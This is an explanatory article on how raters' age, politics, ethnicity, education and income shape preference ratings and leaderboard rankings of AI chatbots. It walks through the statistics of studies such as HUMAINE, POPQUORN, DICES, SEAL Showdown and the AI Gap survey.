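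Prolific recruited participants for 22 groups of roughly similar size. Each country had three age bands (18–34, 35–54 and 55 or over) and four ethnic groups. The US also had three political groups (Democrats, Republicans and independents), and the UK had five, each for a different party. The groups overlapped, so a 25-year-old Hispanic Democrat belonged to three and could take part once for each.

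Raters picked their own topic and chatted with two unnamed models side by side. Each message went to both models at once, which kept the rater's half of the two conversations identical. A conversation had to last at least three turns, and the median was six. An AI monitor warned people who typed single words or pasted the same message repeatedly, and Prolific removed anyone who collected three warnings, less than 1.6% of the sample. Raters then chose the better model, or declared a tie, on five criteria:

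- Core task performance and reasoning: how well the model did what the rater wanted and how sound its reasoning was.
- Communication style and presentation: its language, tone and personality, and whether the level of detail was right.
- Interaction fluidity and adaptiveness: how smoothly it kept the conversation going and adjusted to what the rater wrote.
- Trust, ethics and safety: how reliable, transparent, ethical and safe its answers and behaviour were.
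- Overall winner: which model the rater preferred, all things considered.

The first four came from a pilot in which 514 Americans rated six models on 30 scales. Many of the scales rose and fell together, so Prolific merged them. The pilot asked separately about accuracy, cultural awareness, and bias and stereotypes, but the main study didn't, so it can't show whether groups disagree about cultural sensitivity in particular. Prolific's June 2026 update, *The State of HUMAINE*, reports that a single underlying factor explains 65% of the variation across the five ratings, which suggests that raters mostly record one general impression of which model was better.

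### A formula with terms for the rater and for ties

Twenty-eight models make 378 possible pairs. Each group supplied between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, or about five to seven per pair, which is too few to rank the models in each group simply by counting wins. Prolific instead fitted one formula to everybody's votes together. A model's strength in the eyes of a particular rater is

strength = baseline skill + 0.58 × (age adjustment + ethnicity adjustment + politics adjustment)

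The adjustments are bonuses or penalties that a model gets from raters in a given group. The factor 0.58 is 1/√3, which keeps three adjustments together on the same scale as one. If model A's strength exceeds model B's by d, then

P(A wins) = e^d / Z

P(tie) = ν / Z

P(B wins) = e^(−d) / Z

where Z = e^d + e^(−d) + ν. The tie term ν has a separate value for each criterion. With ν at zero this is the Bradley-Terry formula again, except that a gap of d here counts as 2d there. Two equally strong models tie with probability ν / (2 + ν), so a tie rate of 10% corresponds to a ν of about 0.22 and a tie rate of 65% to about 3.7.

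Take some invented numbers. Model A has a baseline skill of 0.3 and model B of 0.2. Raters aged 18–34 give A an adjustment of +0.26 and B one of −0.26, raters of 55 and over do the reverse, and the middle band favours neither. Ethnicity and politics make no difference. For a young rater,

d = (0.3 − 0.2) + 0.58 × (0.26 + 0.26) = 0.40

With ν at 0.22, A wins 63% of the time, B wins 28%, and they tie 9%. For an older rater, d is −0.20, so A wins 36% of the time, B wins 54%, and they tie 10%.

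A ranking for the whole population also needs each group's share of it. Post-stratification means weighting the groups by their census shares rather than by how many of them happened to take part. If those shares were 25%, 35% and 40% from youngest to oldest, A's average age adjustment would be

0.25 × 0.26 − 0.40 × 0.26 = −0.039

and B's would be +0.039. A's lead over B falls from 0.10 to 0.055. Weighting by a young online crowd, say 60%, 30% and 10%, would raise it to 0.25. If a tie counts as half a win, A takes 52% of the points under the census weights and 61% under the crowd's. A model's score on the leaderboard is the total of such points against every other model, so with 28 models the maximum is 27.

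The adjustments are estimated from the votes, but all the age adjustments for one criterion share a common scale, which Prolific's *HUMAINE* (2025), the post that launched the leaderboard, compares to a volume control. The scale grows if age bands differ consistently across many models; otherwise, the adjustments shrink towards zero. This method, called partial pooling, stops a few odd votes in a small group from producing a dramatic result, but it also shrinks real differences when the data on them is thin. Before any votes are included, the formula assumes a scale of about 0.08 on average, so the 0.26 in the example would be a large effect.

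### Age shifted the rankings most

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. DeepSeek V3 came second, followed by a close group that included Mistral's Magistral Medium and two versions of xAI's Grok.

Petrova and colleagues measured disagreement by how far a model's rank within a group differed from its overall rank. The average difference was 2.8 places across age groups, 1.5 across political groups and 1.3 across ethnic groups. In the US, Magistral Medium ranked 1st among raters aged 18–34 and 5th among those aged 55 and over. In the UK, it ranked 2nd and 10th with the same age groups. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked 1st with the oldest raters in both countries.

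Rankings exaggerate small differences in score. Many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so a slight change in score could move one of them several places, and some reordering would occur even if all groups had the same tastes. The gap between 1.5 and 1.3 is too small to be reliable. In its launch post, which covered 27 models, Prolific had ranked ethnicity above politics as a source of disagreement, though age came first both times.

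It is less clear why age matters. Because raters chose their own topics, a 25-year-old and a 70-year-old may have been judging different kinds of conversation. Age could also stand in for education or experience with chatbots, and the formula doesn't account for either. Older raters chose "tie" somewhat more often than the youngest did, 12.5% of the time against 9.7% for overall winner and 39% against 32% for task performance. For communication style, all age groups chose it 17–20% of the time. Petrova and colleagues suggest that older people find it harder to tell the models apart on usefulness, but older people may just be more willing to choose "tie" when unsure.

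### Weak effects on individuals, visible effects on rankings

By June 2026 the leaderboard covered 51 models and 50,769 votes that picked a clear winner. Prolific by then reported that age, country, education and ethnicity together explain only about 1% of the differences in how people judge, measured by whether someone's ratings all point the same way and how much they write in their comments. The result was similar for which model people choose. Prolific's best predictions of a rater's pick from the conversation were right about 66% of the time, and adding the rater's profile didn't help.

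In the same update, some models' rankings differed by three to four places between the US and the UK. DeepSeek's models and the flagship model of Qwen, another Chinese developer, ranked higher in the US, while Claude Opus and the chat-tuned GPT models ranked higher in the UK.

Both findings can be true because many models are nearly tied. If 52% of one group and 48% of another prefer model A to model B, the two groups rank the models in opposite orders. Yet knowing a person's group raises the chance of guessing their choice only from 50% to 52%. Gaps this small are common on the leaderboard. Bhatia (2026) reports in *GPT-5.6 joins the HUMAINE leaderboard* that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, in 27th place, would beat Claude Opus 4.8 in 52% of matchups and Kimi K2.6 in 49%. HUMAINE is therefore decent evidence that the mix of raters can change the order of similarly rated models, but it does little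 to show that young and old people want very different assistants.

The top of the ranking has changed since the first round. In July 2026, with 54 models ranked, Google's newer Gemini models took the first three places and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came fourth. Two of the GPT-5.6 models, Luna and Sol, entered at 36th and 38th. The third, Terra, had an average place of 24th across the American groups and 27th across the British ones, and in early data Americans aged 18–34 ranked it above the older GPT-5.5. Bhatia cautions that these first-day results have wide error bars. The average shift of 2.8 places by age was calculated from the original 28 models, and the newer reports do not update it.

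### Why 65% of trust ratings were ties

Raters declared a tie in 10% of comparisons on overall winner and in 65% on trust, ethics and safety. Prolific's software tended to pair models that looked evenly matched, which will have raised the number of ties on every criterion. The pairing can't explain the gap between the two figures, since both come from the same conversations.

The models may have been about equally safe, which is the explanation Prolific favoured in its launch post. Prolific also raised the possibility that the criterion did not apply to many of the conversations. A tie is reassuring if the models behaved equally well in a conversation that tested their safety, but it is almost no evidence about safety if the conversation did not test it.

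The conversation topics support the second explanation. An AI classifier labelled 71.5% of the conversations as information seeking and 10.5% as personal advice. Sport and cooking were among the most common subjects, and a request for a recipe gives a model few chances to behave unethically. Health was the most common subject, at 12.9%, so some conversations were about serious matters. In the June 2026 data, cases where a rater trusted one model more but preferred the other overall were concentrated in health, law, relationships and religion, which suggests that raters can tell models apart on trust when the subject gives them a reason to.

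Tests designed to find harmful behaviour also show large differences between models. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues ran 48,540 simulated conversations with ten models. The models' scores for avoiding undesirable behaviour spanned 38.6 points, compared with 15.9 for showing desirable behaviour. An AI judge did the scoring, and the majority view of human experts agreed with it in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed. ImpactBench defines harm broadly, including undermining users' own learning, so its results don't correspond directly to HUMAINE's criterion. They still make it hard to believe that current models are all equally safe.

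Raters may also have missed real differences between models. The trust criterion includes reliability, and the crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' experiment overlooked most of the factual errors in confident answers. A rater who didn't check the facts could easily have called a tie on trust between an accurate model and a subtly wrong one. Overall, the evidence suggests that ordinary conversation gave raters too little to judge. Some ties may have occurred because the models were equally safe, but we can't tell from the votes how many.

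Because ties are so common, a model could also rank first on trust while most raters saw no difference between it and its rivals. With ν at 3.7, a model stronger than its opponent by 0.2 wins about 21% of comparisons, loses 14% and ties the rest. In late 2025 VentureBeat reported that Gemini 3 Pro's trust score had risen to 69%, from 16% for its predecessor. Those figures show how often each model ranked first on trust across demographic groups, not the share of people who trusted it.

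Petrova and colleagues conclude that measuring trust requires conversations designed to test it. Prolific has since built such conversations. Its *Leaderboards* page lists a separate ranking based on 904 scenarios that put models under pressure over several turns, and a health evaluation in which practising clinicians check the advice.

### Limits of the sample, the formula and the sponsor

HUMAINE covers two rich, mainly English-speaking countries, and none of its 22 groups is defined by education, income or gender. Post-stratification can't make up for these gaps because it only corrects the balance between the groups Prolific measured. For example, if the over-55s who sign up for online studies are unusually well educated, giving them their full census weight also gives more weight to the opinions of educated people.

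The formula also assumes that group effects add up, so that being over 55 changes a Democrat's preferences in the same way as a Republican's. Petrova and colleagues tested this on how often people declared ties. Among Americans, combinations of age and politics explained only 7% of the variation between groups beyond what the separate effects predicted. In the UK, combinations of politics and ethnicity explained 50%. The total variation was small, however, and the largest departure from simple addition was 2 percentage points in the US and 8.5 in the UK, where some combinations had very few votes (26 from Black supporters of Reform UK). Because the test covered only ties, it doesn't show whether group effects add up when people choose a winner.

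The paper's three authors all work for Prolific, which has a commercial interest in the finding that representative samples matter. The leaderboard's product page, Prolific's *Beyond Technical Evals*, advertises the company's access to a "diverse, representative pool of verified participants" to AI laboratories. Google's models lead the leaderboard, and another Prolific sales page, *Specialist clinical judgment for healthcare AI evaluation*, lists Google's safety report on Gemini 3 Pro among examples of how AI teams use the company.

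Raters did not know which models they were judging, which protects against favouritism in their votes. Prolific has released the ratings, and *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses them by ethnic group with a different ranking rule. Prolific withholds the conversations to stop developers from tuning models to them, so outsiders can recompute the rankings but cannot check whether a rater who declared a tie on trust had seen any evidence about it.

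## Education and income: how they change ratings and who is missing from the data

The older POPQUORN dataset, unlike HUMAINE's rankings, allows a comparison of raters by education. For *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, Pei and Jurgens (2023) collected 45,000 annotations from a Prolific sample of 1,484 Americans that matched the US population by sex, age and race. Participants worked on office emails, Reddit comments and reading-test passages. None of these texts was a chatbot answer, so any conclusion about AI assistants is an inference.

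### Politeness ratings of the same emails

In the politeness task, 506 people gave 25,042 ratings to 3,718 emails. Some came from the archive of Enron, an American energy company. The rest were Enron emails that 257 other participants had made more polite for POPQUORN's rewriting task. Each rater read 50 emails, imagined that a colleague had sent them, and scored their politeness from 1 to 5.

Different raters saw different emails, so a group's average could be low because its members were strict or because they happened to get ruder emails. Pei and Jurgens used a mixed-effects regression to separate the two:

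rating = 3.167 + gender + race + age + education + baseline of the email + error

The 3.167 is the expected score when someone in the reference group, Asian men aged 18–25 with a high-school education, rates an average email. Gender, race, age and education are fixed effects, so each adds the same amount for everyone in a category. The emails' baselines are random effects. Each email has its own baseline, but the formula treats all the baselines as draws from one distribution, which keeps an email with few ratings from getting an extreme value.

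With everything else equal, raters with a college degree scored an email 0.145 points lower than high-school graduates did, and raters with a graduate degree scored it 0.135 points lower. The two gaps are nearly equal, which suggests that ratings differ between people with and without a college degree, and that a graduate degree adds little to the difference.

This effect is small, about 4% of the scale's full range. Rewriting the emails to be more polite raised their average score from 2.8 to 3.6, more than five times as much. Age also mattered more, since people aged 50–54 scored emails 0.305 points higher than the youngest group. Black raters scored them 0.192 points higher than Asian raters, while women scored them only 0.042 points lower than men.

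The effect is also less certain than the published standard error of 0.015 implies, because the regression has no term for the individual rater. Someone strict about one email is probably strict about the other 49, so 50 ratings from one person carry less information than single ratings from 50 people. A common correction multiplies the standard error by

√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of ratings per person and ρ is the share of the leftover variation that comes from lasting differences between people. If ρ were 0.1, the standard error would rise to about 0.036, and the college effect would still be nearly four standard errors from zero. If ρ were 0.5, the effect would be just under two standard errors from zero, too close to call. The difference is probably real, but much less secure than it looks.

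Even if this difference were well established, it might not change how an assistant is trained. Reward models learn only from the gap between two answers, and if graduates rate every text 0.145 lower, the gap between the politer text and the blunter one stays the same. To change that gap, education would have to alter how much politeness affects ratings, which this regression does not test. A uniform shift matters more when a company uses single scores, such as thumbs-up clicks, and graduates and non-graduates have rated different answers.

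### Offensiveness and a reading test

In POPQUORN's offensiveness task, 262 people gave 13,036 ratings to 1,500 Reddit comments. Education made no significant difference to the ratings. College graduates rated comments 0.015 points less offensive than high-school graduates did, and people with graduate degrees rated them 0.052 points more offensive. The regression has no term for individual raters, which makes false positives more likely, so the lack of a significant difference is fairly convincing evidence, at least against a large effect.

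The question-answering task had right and wrong answers. Each of 459 people read ten passages with one question each and highlighted the words that answered it. Of the 1,000 questions, 305 had no answer in the passage. Pei and Jurgens scored the highlighting with a measure called F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the highlighted words that belong to the official answer, and recall is the share of the official answer that the person highlighted. If someone highlights ten words that include all five words of the official answer, their precision is 0.5, their recall is 1 and their F1 is 0.67.

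People with graduate degrees scored 0.060 higher than high-school graduates, on a baseline of 0.580. College graduates scored 0.027 higher, but that difference was not statistically significant. Some of the gap may reflect neater highlighting. Pei and Jurgens inspected 50 questions on which the participants' combined answer had lost marks, and found that people had mostly located the right answer but highlighted too much around it. In eight of the 50, participants had found the correct answer and the official answer key was wrong.

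### Education and judgments of chatbot safety

The fullest analysis of how chatbot ratings vary with education uses DICES, a dataset of safety ratings. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) examined 101,286 assessments of 1,340 conversations by 252 raters in the United States and India. The people chatting had tried to provoke the chatbot into saying something harmful. Raters judged its last reply on a list of possible problems, including harmful content, unfair bias and misinformation. If a rater marked the reply "unsafe" on any of these, the whole assessment counted as unsafe.

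Homan and colleagues used a formula with a term for each rater as well as each conversation, which largely avoids POPQUORN's problem. They found that raters with a high-school education or less had 1.31 times the odds of giving a less safe verdict, compared with college-educated raters (95% interval 0.95 to 1.78). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If a college-educated rater had a 30% chance of calling a given reply something other than safe, the less educated rater's chance would be 36%, though anything from 29% to 43% would fit the data.

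The estimate also depends on the form of the model. When the researchers let the effect of education differ by ethnicity, the odds ratio for White raters was 0.98, which is almost no effect. Individual raters differed far more than the education groups. A rater one standard deviation stricter than average had about 2.5 times the average rater's odds of giving a less safe verdict. Only 50 raters had a high-school education or less, compared with 196 with a college education, so a modest effect could easily have gone undetected in DICES.

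Homan and colleagues do report one education effect, for Indigenous raters. Having no college education multiplied these raters' odds of an unsafe verdict by a further 3.12 compared with its effect among White raters. They call the result striking, but the interval runs from 0.79 to 15.71, and the dataset has only ten Indigenous raters, so one or two unusually cautious people could have produced the result. This is too little evidence to support a claim about Indigenous raters, but it is a reason to recruit more of them, with varied levels of education.

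In the larger and newer HUMAINE data, raters' profiles explained very little of how individuals judge, which is consistent with the main DICES result.

### Medical advice in Bangalore

Few chatbot studies recruit as many people without degrees as with them. *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (Raghunath, Thies and Jain, 2026) is an exception. Its 200 participants came from one large campus in Bangalore, where researchers and engineers work alongside drivers, kitchen staff and security guards. About half had no schooling beyond grade 12.

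Participants compared pairs of chatbot transcripts about a cold, a toddler's diarrhoea and a tension headache. Both chatbots made the same correct diagnosis, but one followed clinical guidelines and the other recommended what many local doctors prescribe: an antibiotic for the cold, antidiarrhoeal medicine for the toddler and an injection for the headache. Most of the first 100 participants chose the customary but medically worse treatment when asked whose advice they would accept.

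For the other 100, the researchers added a short note before the guideline advice. For the cold, it explained that antibiotics treat bacterial infections and that a cold isn't one. Preferences moved towards the guideline advice in both education groups. Many of the original choices therefore seem to have come from what people expected of doctors, and a sentence of context could change them whatever the person's schooling. The researchers compared two separate groups, both recruited by approaching people on campus, so some of the movement may come from who happened to take part.

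### Showdown: a highly educated crowd and no ranking by education

A leaderboard with enough votes could test whether graduates and non-graduates rank models differently. In *Introducing SEAL Showdown*, Gu (2025) promised that users of Scale AI's Showdown leaderboard would be able to see "how models perform for people like them", with education level among the categories. The launch post reports findings by region, language and age, for example that Gemini tied for first place among users over 50. Neither the post nor the technical report ranks models by education.

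According to Scale AI's technical report, 88.6% of the voters were college-educated and 5.1% had a high-school education or less. The remaining 6.4% fell under "other", which includes vocational training. The voters' median age was 31.

Scale AI inferred these levels from résumés, using loose categories. "College" includes people still enrolled in a degree. "Professional" includes anyone who has finished a degree, even a bachelor's, and works in a professional field. The report's claim that 56.6% of users hold "an advanced or professional degree" combines this category with the doctoral one, so its own definitions don't support it. The voters are also contributors to Outlier, Scale AI's platform for data work, who get free access to leading models. People with little education or work experience to put on a résumé are unlikely to be among them.

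Scale AI has published results by profession, which overlaps with both education and income. Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*, sorted users into twelve professional categories and asked whether a user's category helped to predict votes in 108,176 comparisons. They fitted the Showdown formula with and without extra terms for profession, then compared how well each version explained the votes:

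LR = 2 × (log-likelihood with profession − log-likelihood without)

The likelihood-ratio statistic (LR) was 392.62 for 209 extra terms. If those terms had no real effect, LR would average about 209, so the better fit is very unlikely to be due to chance. LR was still 304.65 when the formula also accounted for the prompt's topic.

The effect of profession is statistically clear but tiny. An LR of 392.62 spread over all the comparisons means that knowing the profession raised the predicted probability of a typical vote by about 0.2%, say from 60% to 60.1%, and useless terms would have produced more than half of that increase. The average may hide larger differences for particular tasks. In coding comparisons, software engineers favoured Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models more than other users did, which could be because they judge code better or because they ask for different code.

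### The AI Gap survey: status and what people ask

Differences in what people ask chatbots are easier to document than differences in which answers they prefer. Bassignana, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2025), in *The AI Gap*, surveyed 1,000 native English speakers, mostly in the UK and US, through Prolific. They measured socioeconomic status with the MacArthur scale, where people place themselves on a picture of a ten-rung ladder with the most privileged at the top. They classed rungs 1–3 as lower class, 4–7 as middle and 8–10 as upper. They also asked participants to copy in their last ten chatbot prompts, and collected 6,482.

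Among 997 people, those of higher social status used chatbots more often. The association was modest, at about 0.18 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (a perfect match), based on a chi-squared statistic of 67.79. Middle- and upper-class participants used chatbots more for work, study, writing, coding and data analysis. Lower-class participants used them relatively more for entertainment, brainstorming, general knowledge and conversation.

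| | Lower (1–3) | Middle (4–7) | Upper (8–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length of a prompt, in words | 27.0 | 22.3 | 18.4 |
| Average concreteness of its words (1 = abstract, 5 = concrete) | 2.66 | 2.63 | 2.57 |
| Prompts with greetings, thanks and similar phrases | 6.34% | 5.08% | 4.29% |
| Prompts with jargon | 3.32% | 4.16% | 4.94% |

The difference in length is large, and it is statistically significant between the lower and upper groups. The concreteness scores come from a list of 40,000 English words that volunteers rated from abstract to concrete. The upper group's score differs significantly from the others, but by less than a tenth of a point. The differences in greetings and jargon could be due to chance, although the paper's abstract presents the use of "hello" and "thank you" as a finding.

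It is not clear why richer people write shorter prompts. Bassignana and colleagues suggest that a wider vocabulary lets them say more in fewer words, but they found no significant difference between the groups on their measures of vocabulary. Practice is another possible explanation, since upper-class participants used chatbots more and may have learned how little they need to type.

The groups' prompts also differ within a topic. On money, one person in the lower group asked how to reduce debt, and one in the upper group asked how long to invest for. On work, requests ranged from a covering letter for a restaurant job to strategies for managing a team. But the groups' prompts overlap a good deal. A simple program that predicted a writer's class from a prompt's words scored 39 out of 100, compared with 25 for always guessing the most common class.

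Education is also linked to some kinds of chatbot use but not others. *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026) tested five kinds of use among regular users. Those with a degree had 86% higher odds of using chatbots for practical tasks and 45% higher odds of using them for collaboration and planning. Education made no significant difference to the other three kinds.

### How identical tastes can produce different rankings

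Neither survey asked people to rate answers, but people who write different prompts can give different ratings even if they would judge the same answer alike. This could happen with the models Scale AI compared in Showdown. On difficult prompts, versions of Claude that reason at length before answering did better than versions that do not, but they had little or no advantage on easier prompts.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reasoning version wins 60% of comparisons on hard prompts and 48% on easy ones, whoever is judging. In a group that sends hard prompts half the time, it wins

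0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 48% = 54%

of comparisons. In a group that sends them a tenth of the time, it wins

0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 48% = 49.2%.

The two groups rank the versions in opposite orders, though their members agree about every single answer.

Professionals ask harder questions in their own fields. Gu and colleagues classed 61.2% of medical professionals' health prompts and 50.7% of legal professionals' legal prompts as highly difficult. Professionals also ask about different subjects. Health workers wrote 24% of the prompts about treating severe psychiatric disorders but under 3% of those about exercise. A ranking by profession, education or income therefore reflects both what people like and what they ask, unless everyone rates answers to the same prompts. Controlling for broad topics, as Gu and colleagues did, removes only part of the problem, because psychiatric treatment and exercise both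 count as health.

The mix of prompts directly affects a leaderboard's ranking, because the leaderboard averages over prompts. It affects training less directly, because a reward model scores each answer in the context of its prompt and can learn different standards for a legal brief and a letter to a landlord. But the model will learn little about kinds of requests that its raters rarely send or see.

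This may matter most for people of lower status. Bassignana and colleagues observe that many tasks common among higher-status users, such as mathematical problems and summaries, can be tested against a known correct answer, while those more common among lower-status users depend more on human preference. If so, the people who most need preference ratings are scarce in a crowd like Showdown's. Nobody has yet measured whether that scarcity leads to less suitable answers for them.

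### Knowledge, reading ease, politeness norms and requests

When graduates and non-graduates rate answers differently, it may be because they differ in what they know, how easily they read, what they consider polite or what they asked for. The remedy depends on the cause.

If knowledge explains the gap, people with more schooling should mark down errors that others miss, and the gap should shrink once everyone has the relevant facts. The Bangalore note had roughly this effect, though it changed the ratings of both education groups and may have reassured people as much as informed them. General schooling is a poor measure of expertise. The studies of experts and lay raters described earlier concern training in a particular subject, and a history degree doesn't help a rater spot a wrong dose. Where knowledge is the cause, fact-checking or specialists might fix the ratings, but adding more untrained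 raters of any background won't.

Reading ease is separate from knowledge, because a person may know a subject well and still find a dense answer about it tiring. POPQUORN's reading test is more relevant to reading ease than to knowledge, since the answers were in the passages. The Bangalore researchers read transcripts aloud to anyone who was not comfortable reading, which paid online tasks rarely offer. A direct test would give more and less educated raters the same content in plain and dense versions. If their ratings differed only on the dense version, a preference for the plain one among less educated raters would be useful information about what serves them rather than a sign of poor judgment.

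POPQUORN's email ratings are the best evidence for a difference in norms of politeness. The emails contained nothing to fact-check, and the originals were at most 100 words long, so neither knowledge nor reading ease explains graduates' lower ratings well. Graduates also don't seem to give lower ratings in general, since they didn't do so for offensiveness, though different people did that task. Pei and Jurgens connect the result to social status. A simpler possibility is that graduates more often work in offices and have a firmer idea of what a courteous email looks like. If the groups differ in their norms, neither is wrong, and a tone based on their average rating may suit neither.

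When both groups rate the same answers to the same prompts, differences in what they ask chatbots cannot affect the ratings. Such differences could explain results from Showdown and HUMAINE, where people write their own prompts, but not from POPQUORN and DICES, which gave raters texts that other people had produced. But with fixed prompts, raters judge answers to questions they would never have asked. Ideally, an experiment would let people write their own prompts, then have members of every group rate the answers to all of them.

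### Why education and income are hard to separate

Pei and Jurgens had no income term in their regressions, so the education figures may partly reflect income. With invented numbers, suppose that education has no effect on politeness ratings, that each step up in income band lowers them by 0.05, and that graduates are on average two bands above everyone else. A regression without income would then report an education effect of

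0 + 2 × (−0.05) = −0.10,

all of it due to income.

Adding income to the formula removes this error but creates another difficulty. When education and income rise together, the data contain few people who have much of one and little of the other, and only those people show which of the two matters. The standard error of the education effect grows by a factor of

1 / √(1 − r²)

where r is the correlation between education and income. At a correlation of 0.5 the standard error grows by 15%, which a larger sample easily makes up. At 0.8 it grows by 67%, and the study needs almost three times as many people for the same precision. Poorly paid postgraduates and prosperous tradespeople without degrees are especially valuable here, and a study could recruit them on purpose.

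Controlling for income can also hide part of education's effect. A degree often leads to a better-paid job, so if education changes someone's tastes partly by changing their working life, an analysis that holds income fixed will miss that part. Whether to include income depends on the question. A company that wants to know whose ratings it lacks can compare the groups without adjusting for income. A researcher who wants to know whether schooling itself changes ratings has to decide whether to count changes that come through work and income.

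People's place on the MacArthur ladder combines income, education, occupation and their sense of how they compare with others, so the ladder doesn't solve the problem. Bassignana and colleagues chose it partly because that sense affects behaviour. They also warn that most people compare themselves with their peers and put themselves near the middle. A teacher and a builder on the same rung may have very different incomes.

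The DICES analysis and Showdown's published user tables have no income figures. Sparrow includes a table of household incomes but doesn't break down raters' choices by income. The AI Gap survey measured socioeconomic status but not preferences between answers. Any claim that richer and poorer people prefer different chatbot answers therefore rests on inference from their prompts, jobs or education.

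### Who paid online panels miss

A sample can match the population on some characteristics and differ widely on others. POPQUORN's participants matched the US population by sex, age and race, but about two-thirds of those who rated offensiveness or politeness and gave their education were college-educated, compared with about a third in the Census (Brown, Atreja and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*). In *Not Like Us, Hunty* (2025), a study of reactions to chatbots that use African American English or queer slang, over 70% of participants had at least a bachelor's degree and under 20% had no education beyond high school. That study recruited from particular language communities, so it does not describe online panels as a whole, but its sample also skews toward the college-educated.

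Paid panels miss low-income people who lack a computer, free time or confidence in reading long texts on a screen. The AI Gap survey found that even among Prolific's members, lower-class participants had less daily access to laptops and tablets, though similar access to smartphones. Ratings from ordinary users also leave out people who don't use chatbots. In *Conversational AI as a Catalyst for Informal Learning* (2025), non-users clustered in the lower income brackets and none earned over €100,000, compared with nearly 10% of those who used chatbots to learn. This is only weak evidence because the group of non-users was very small.

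Surgeons and company directors have little reason to take part in surveys that pay as little as POPQUORN ($12 an hour) or the AI Gap survey (£9). Bassignana and colleagues expected Prolific to lean towards the middle and lower classes. Their first large round brought in so many people from the middle rungs of the ladder that they recruited another 380 from the two ends. This filled the categories, but someone who chooses rung 8 and also does surveys for £9 an hour may not resemble other well-off people. Similarly, a poor person who is at ease with online work may not resemble one who isn't.

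Reweighting can restore a group's share at a price. Suppose a leaderboard had Showdown's 5.1% of users with a high-school education or less and wanted them to count for 40%. Each of their votes would need a weight of about 7.8, and everyone else's a weight of about 0.63. If each user casts one vote, the share of the sample's precision that survives is

1 / (0.40² / 0.051 + 0.60² / 0.949) = 28%,

so 1,000 votes would be worth about 284. Weighting also assumes that the few less educated users in the sample think like the many outside it, and for people who upload résumés to a data-work platform this is doubtful.

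The evidence that language models can stand in for the missing raters is poor, though using them would be cheaper. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) had 23 open models judge texts from POPQUORN and a set of tweets, then compared the spread of each model's ratings with the spread among groups of real people. When not told whom to imitate, every model came closest to college-educated raters. Telling the models to answer as a member of a particular group moved their ratings towards those of majority groups and away from those of minority groups, especially on offensiveness.

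Brown and colleagues compared three other models with individual raters and found smaller, less consistent gaps between education groups. The models agreed more with college-educated raters about politeness but less about offensiveness, and their probability of agreeing with any one group stayed between 46% and 55%. Disagreement among the human raters about a text predicted the models' agreement far better than the raters' education did. The two studies differ on how much more closely models match graduates' ratings, but neither gives a reason to trust a model to imitate people who have not been surveyed.

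## Sensitivity to social groups: American and German raters, and models trained on their ratings

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) examines whether groups rate answers differently and whether the difference carries over into a trained model. Surveys and leaderboards can show only the first. The researchers collected ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, then trained models on one group's ratings at a time: women or men, liberals or conservatives, White or Black raters.

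Each person rated five answers for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", giving 27,375 ratings in all. The study recruited participants through Prolific between September 2024 and January 2025, and they reported their age, gender, country, ethnicity and politics. The study has no data on education or income, so some of the differences it found by ethnicity or politics could be due to those instead.

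### Answers from an unfiltered model

All the prompts concerned gender, and most came from collections built to provoke or expose bad behaviour in chatbots. The answers came from Wizard-Vicuna-7B-Uncensored, a small open model without safety filtering. To get a range of viewpoints, the researchers told it to answer as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person, told it to focus on equality, or gave it no instruction. Software translated the prompts and answers into German, and a native speaker checked the translations.

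Some of the rated answers are very unlike what a leading assistant would write. One lists tortures for a man who killed a girl, and another accepts the claim that Australian women are stupid and blames their schooling. The gaps between groups may be different when people compare two polite, competent answers. They could be smaller, because no one is being insulted, or larger, because no answer is so bad that everyone marks it down.

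A third answer responds to a crude complaint about women by describing them as caring, nurturing and "a blessing and a gift to humanity". A rater could reasonably call this both warm and stereotyped. Of the answers that raters found emotionally aware, they also rated 33.5% as stereotyped and 20.8% as toxic.

Participants first read a definition of each quality. Sensitivity meant giving "thoughtful, encouraging, and open responses that promote self-growth and transparent conversations". The wording comes from research on chatbots as emotional support for queer young people. It describes a supportive manner, which is only a small part of cultural sensitivity, so the sensitivity ratings are best read as ratings of supportiveness. An answer can be thoughtful and encouraging and still get a family's religion wrong or recommend something the user's community considers shameful. Culture comes up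 only in the definition of toxicity, which includes attacks on cultural groups, and the item on stereotypes covers only gender.

### What "58% higher" means

The odds of giving a higher sensitivity rating were 58% higher for Black raters than for White raters, and 27.9% higher for conservatives than for liberals. The abstract reports the 27.9% figure for emotional awareness, but the body and the regression table report it for sensitivity. The odds of giving a higher helpfulness rating were 40.6% lower for raters aged 51–60 than for those aged 18–30.

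They come from an ordinal regression, a method for ratings that have an order but no fixed distance between them. Nothing guarantees that the step from "disagree" to "neutral" is as big as the step from "neutral" to "agree". Ali and colleagues first merged the five points into three (disagree, neutral, agree). In simplified form, their formula is

log odds of a rating above step k = group effects + rater + context − threshold k

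The formula has two thresholds, one between "disagree" and "neutral" and one between "neutral" and "agree". The group effects add up the effects of a rater's country, gender, age, politics and ethnicity, and they shift the odds equally at both thresholds. The rater term, as in the DICES analysis, allows for generous or strict individuals. The paper uses "context" to mean the five instructions given to the model, so the formula seems to adjust for the instruction but not for each separate answer. Since participants were given answers at random, not adjusting for each answer should add noise rather than favour one group.

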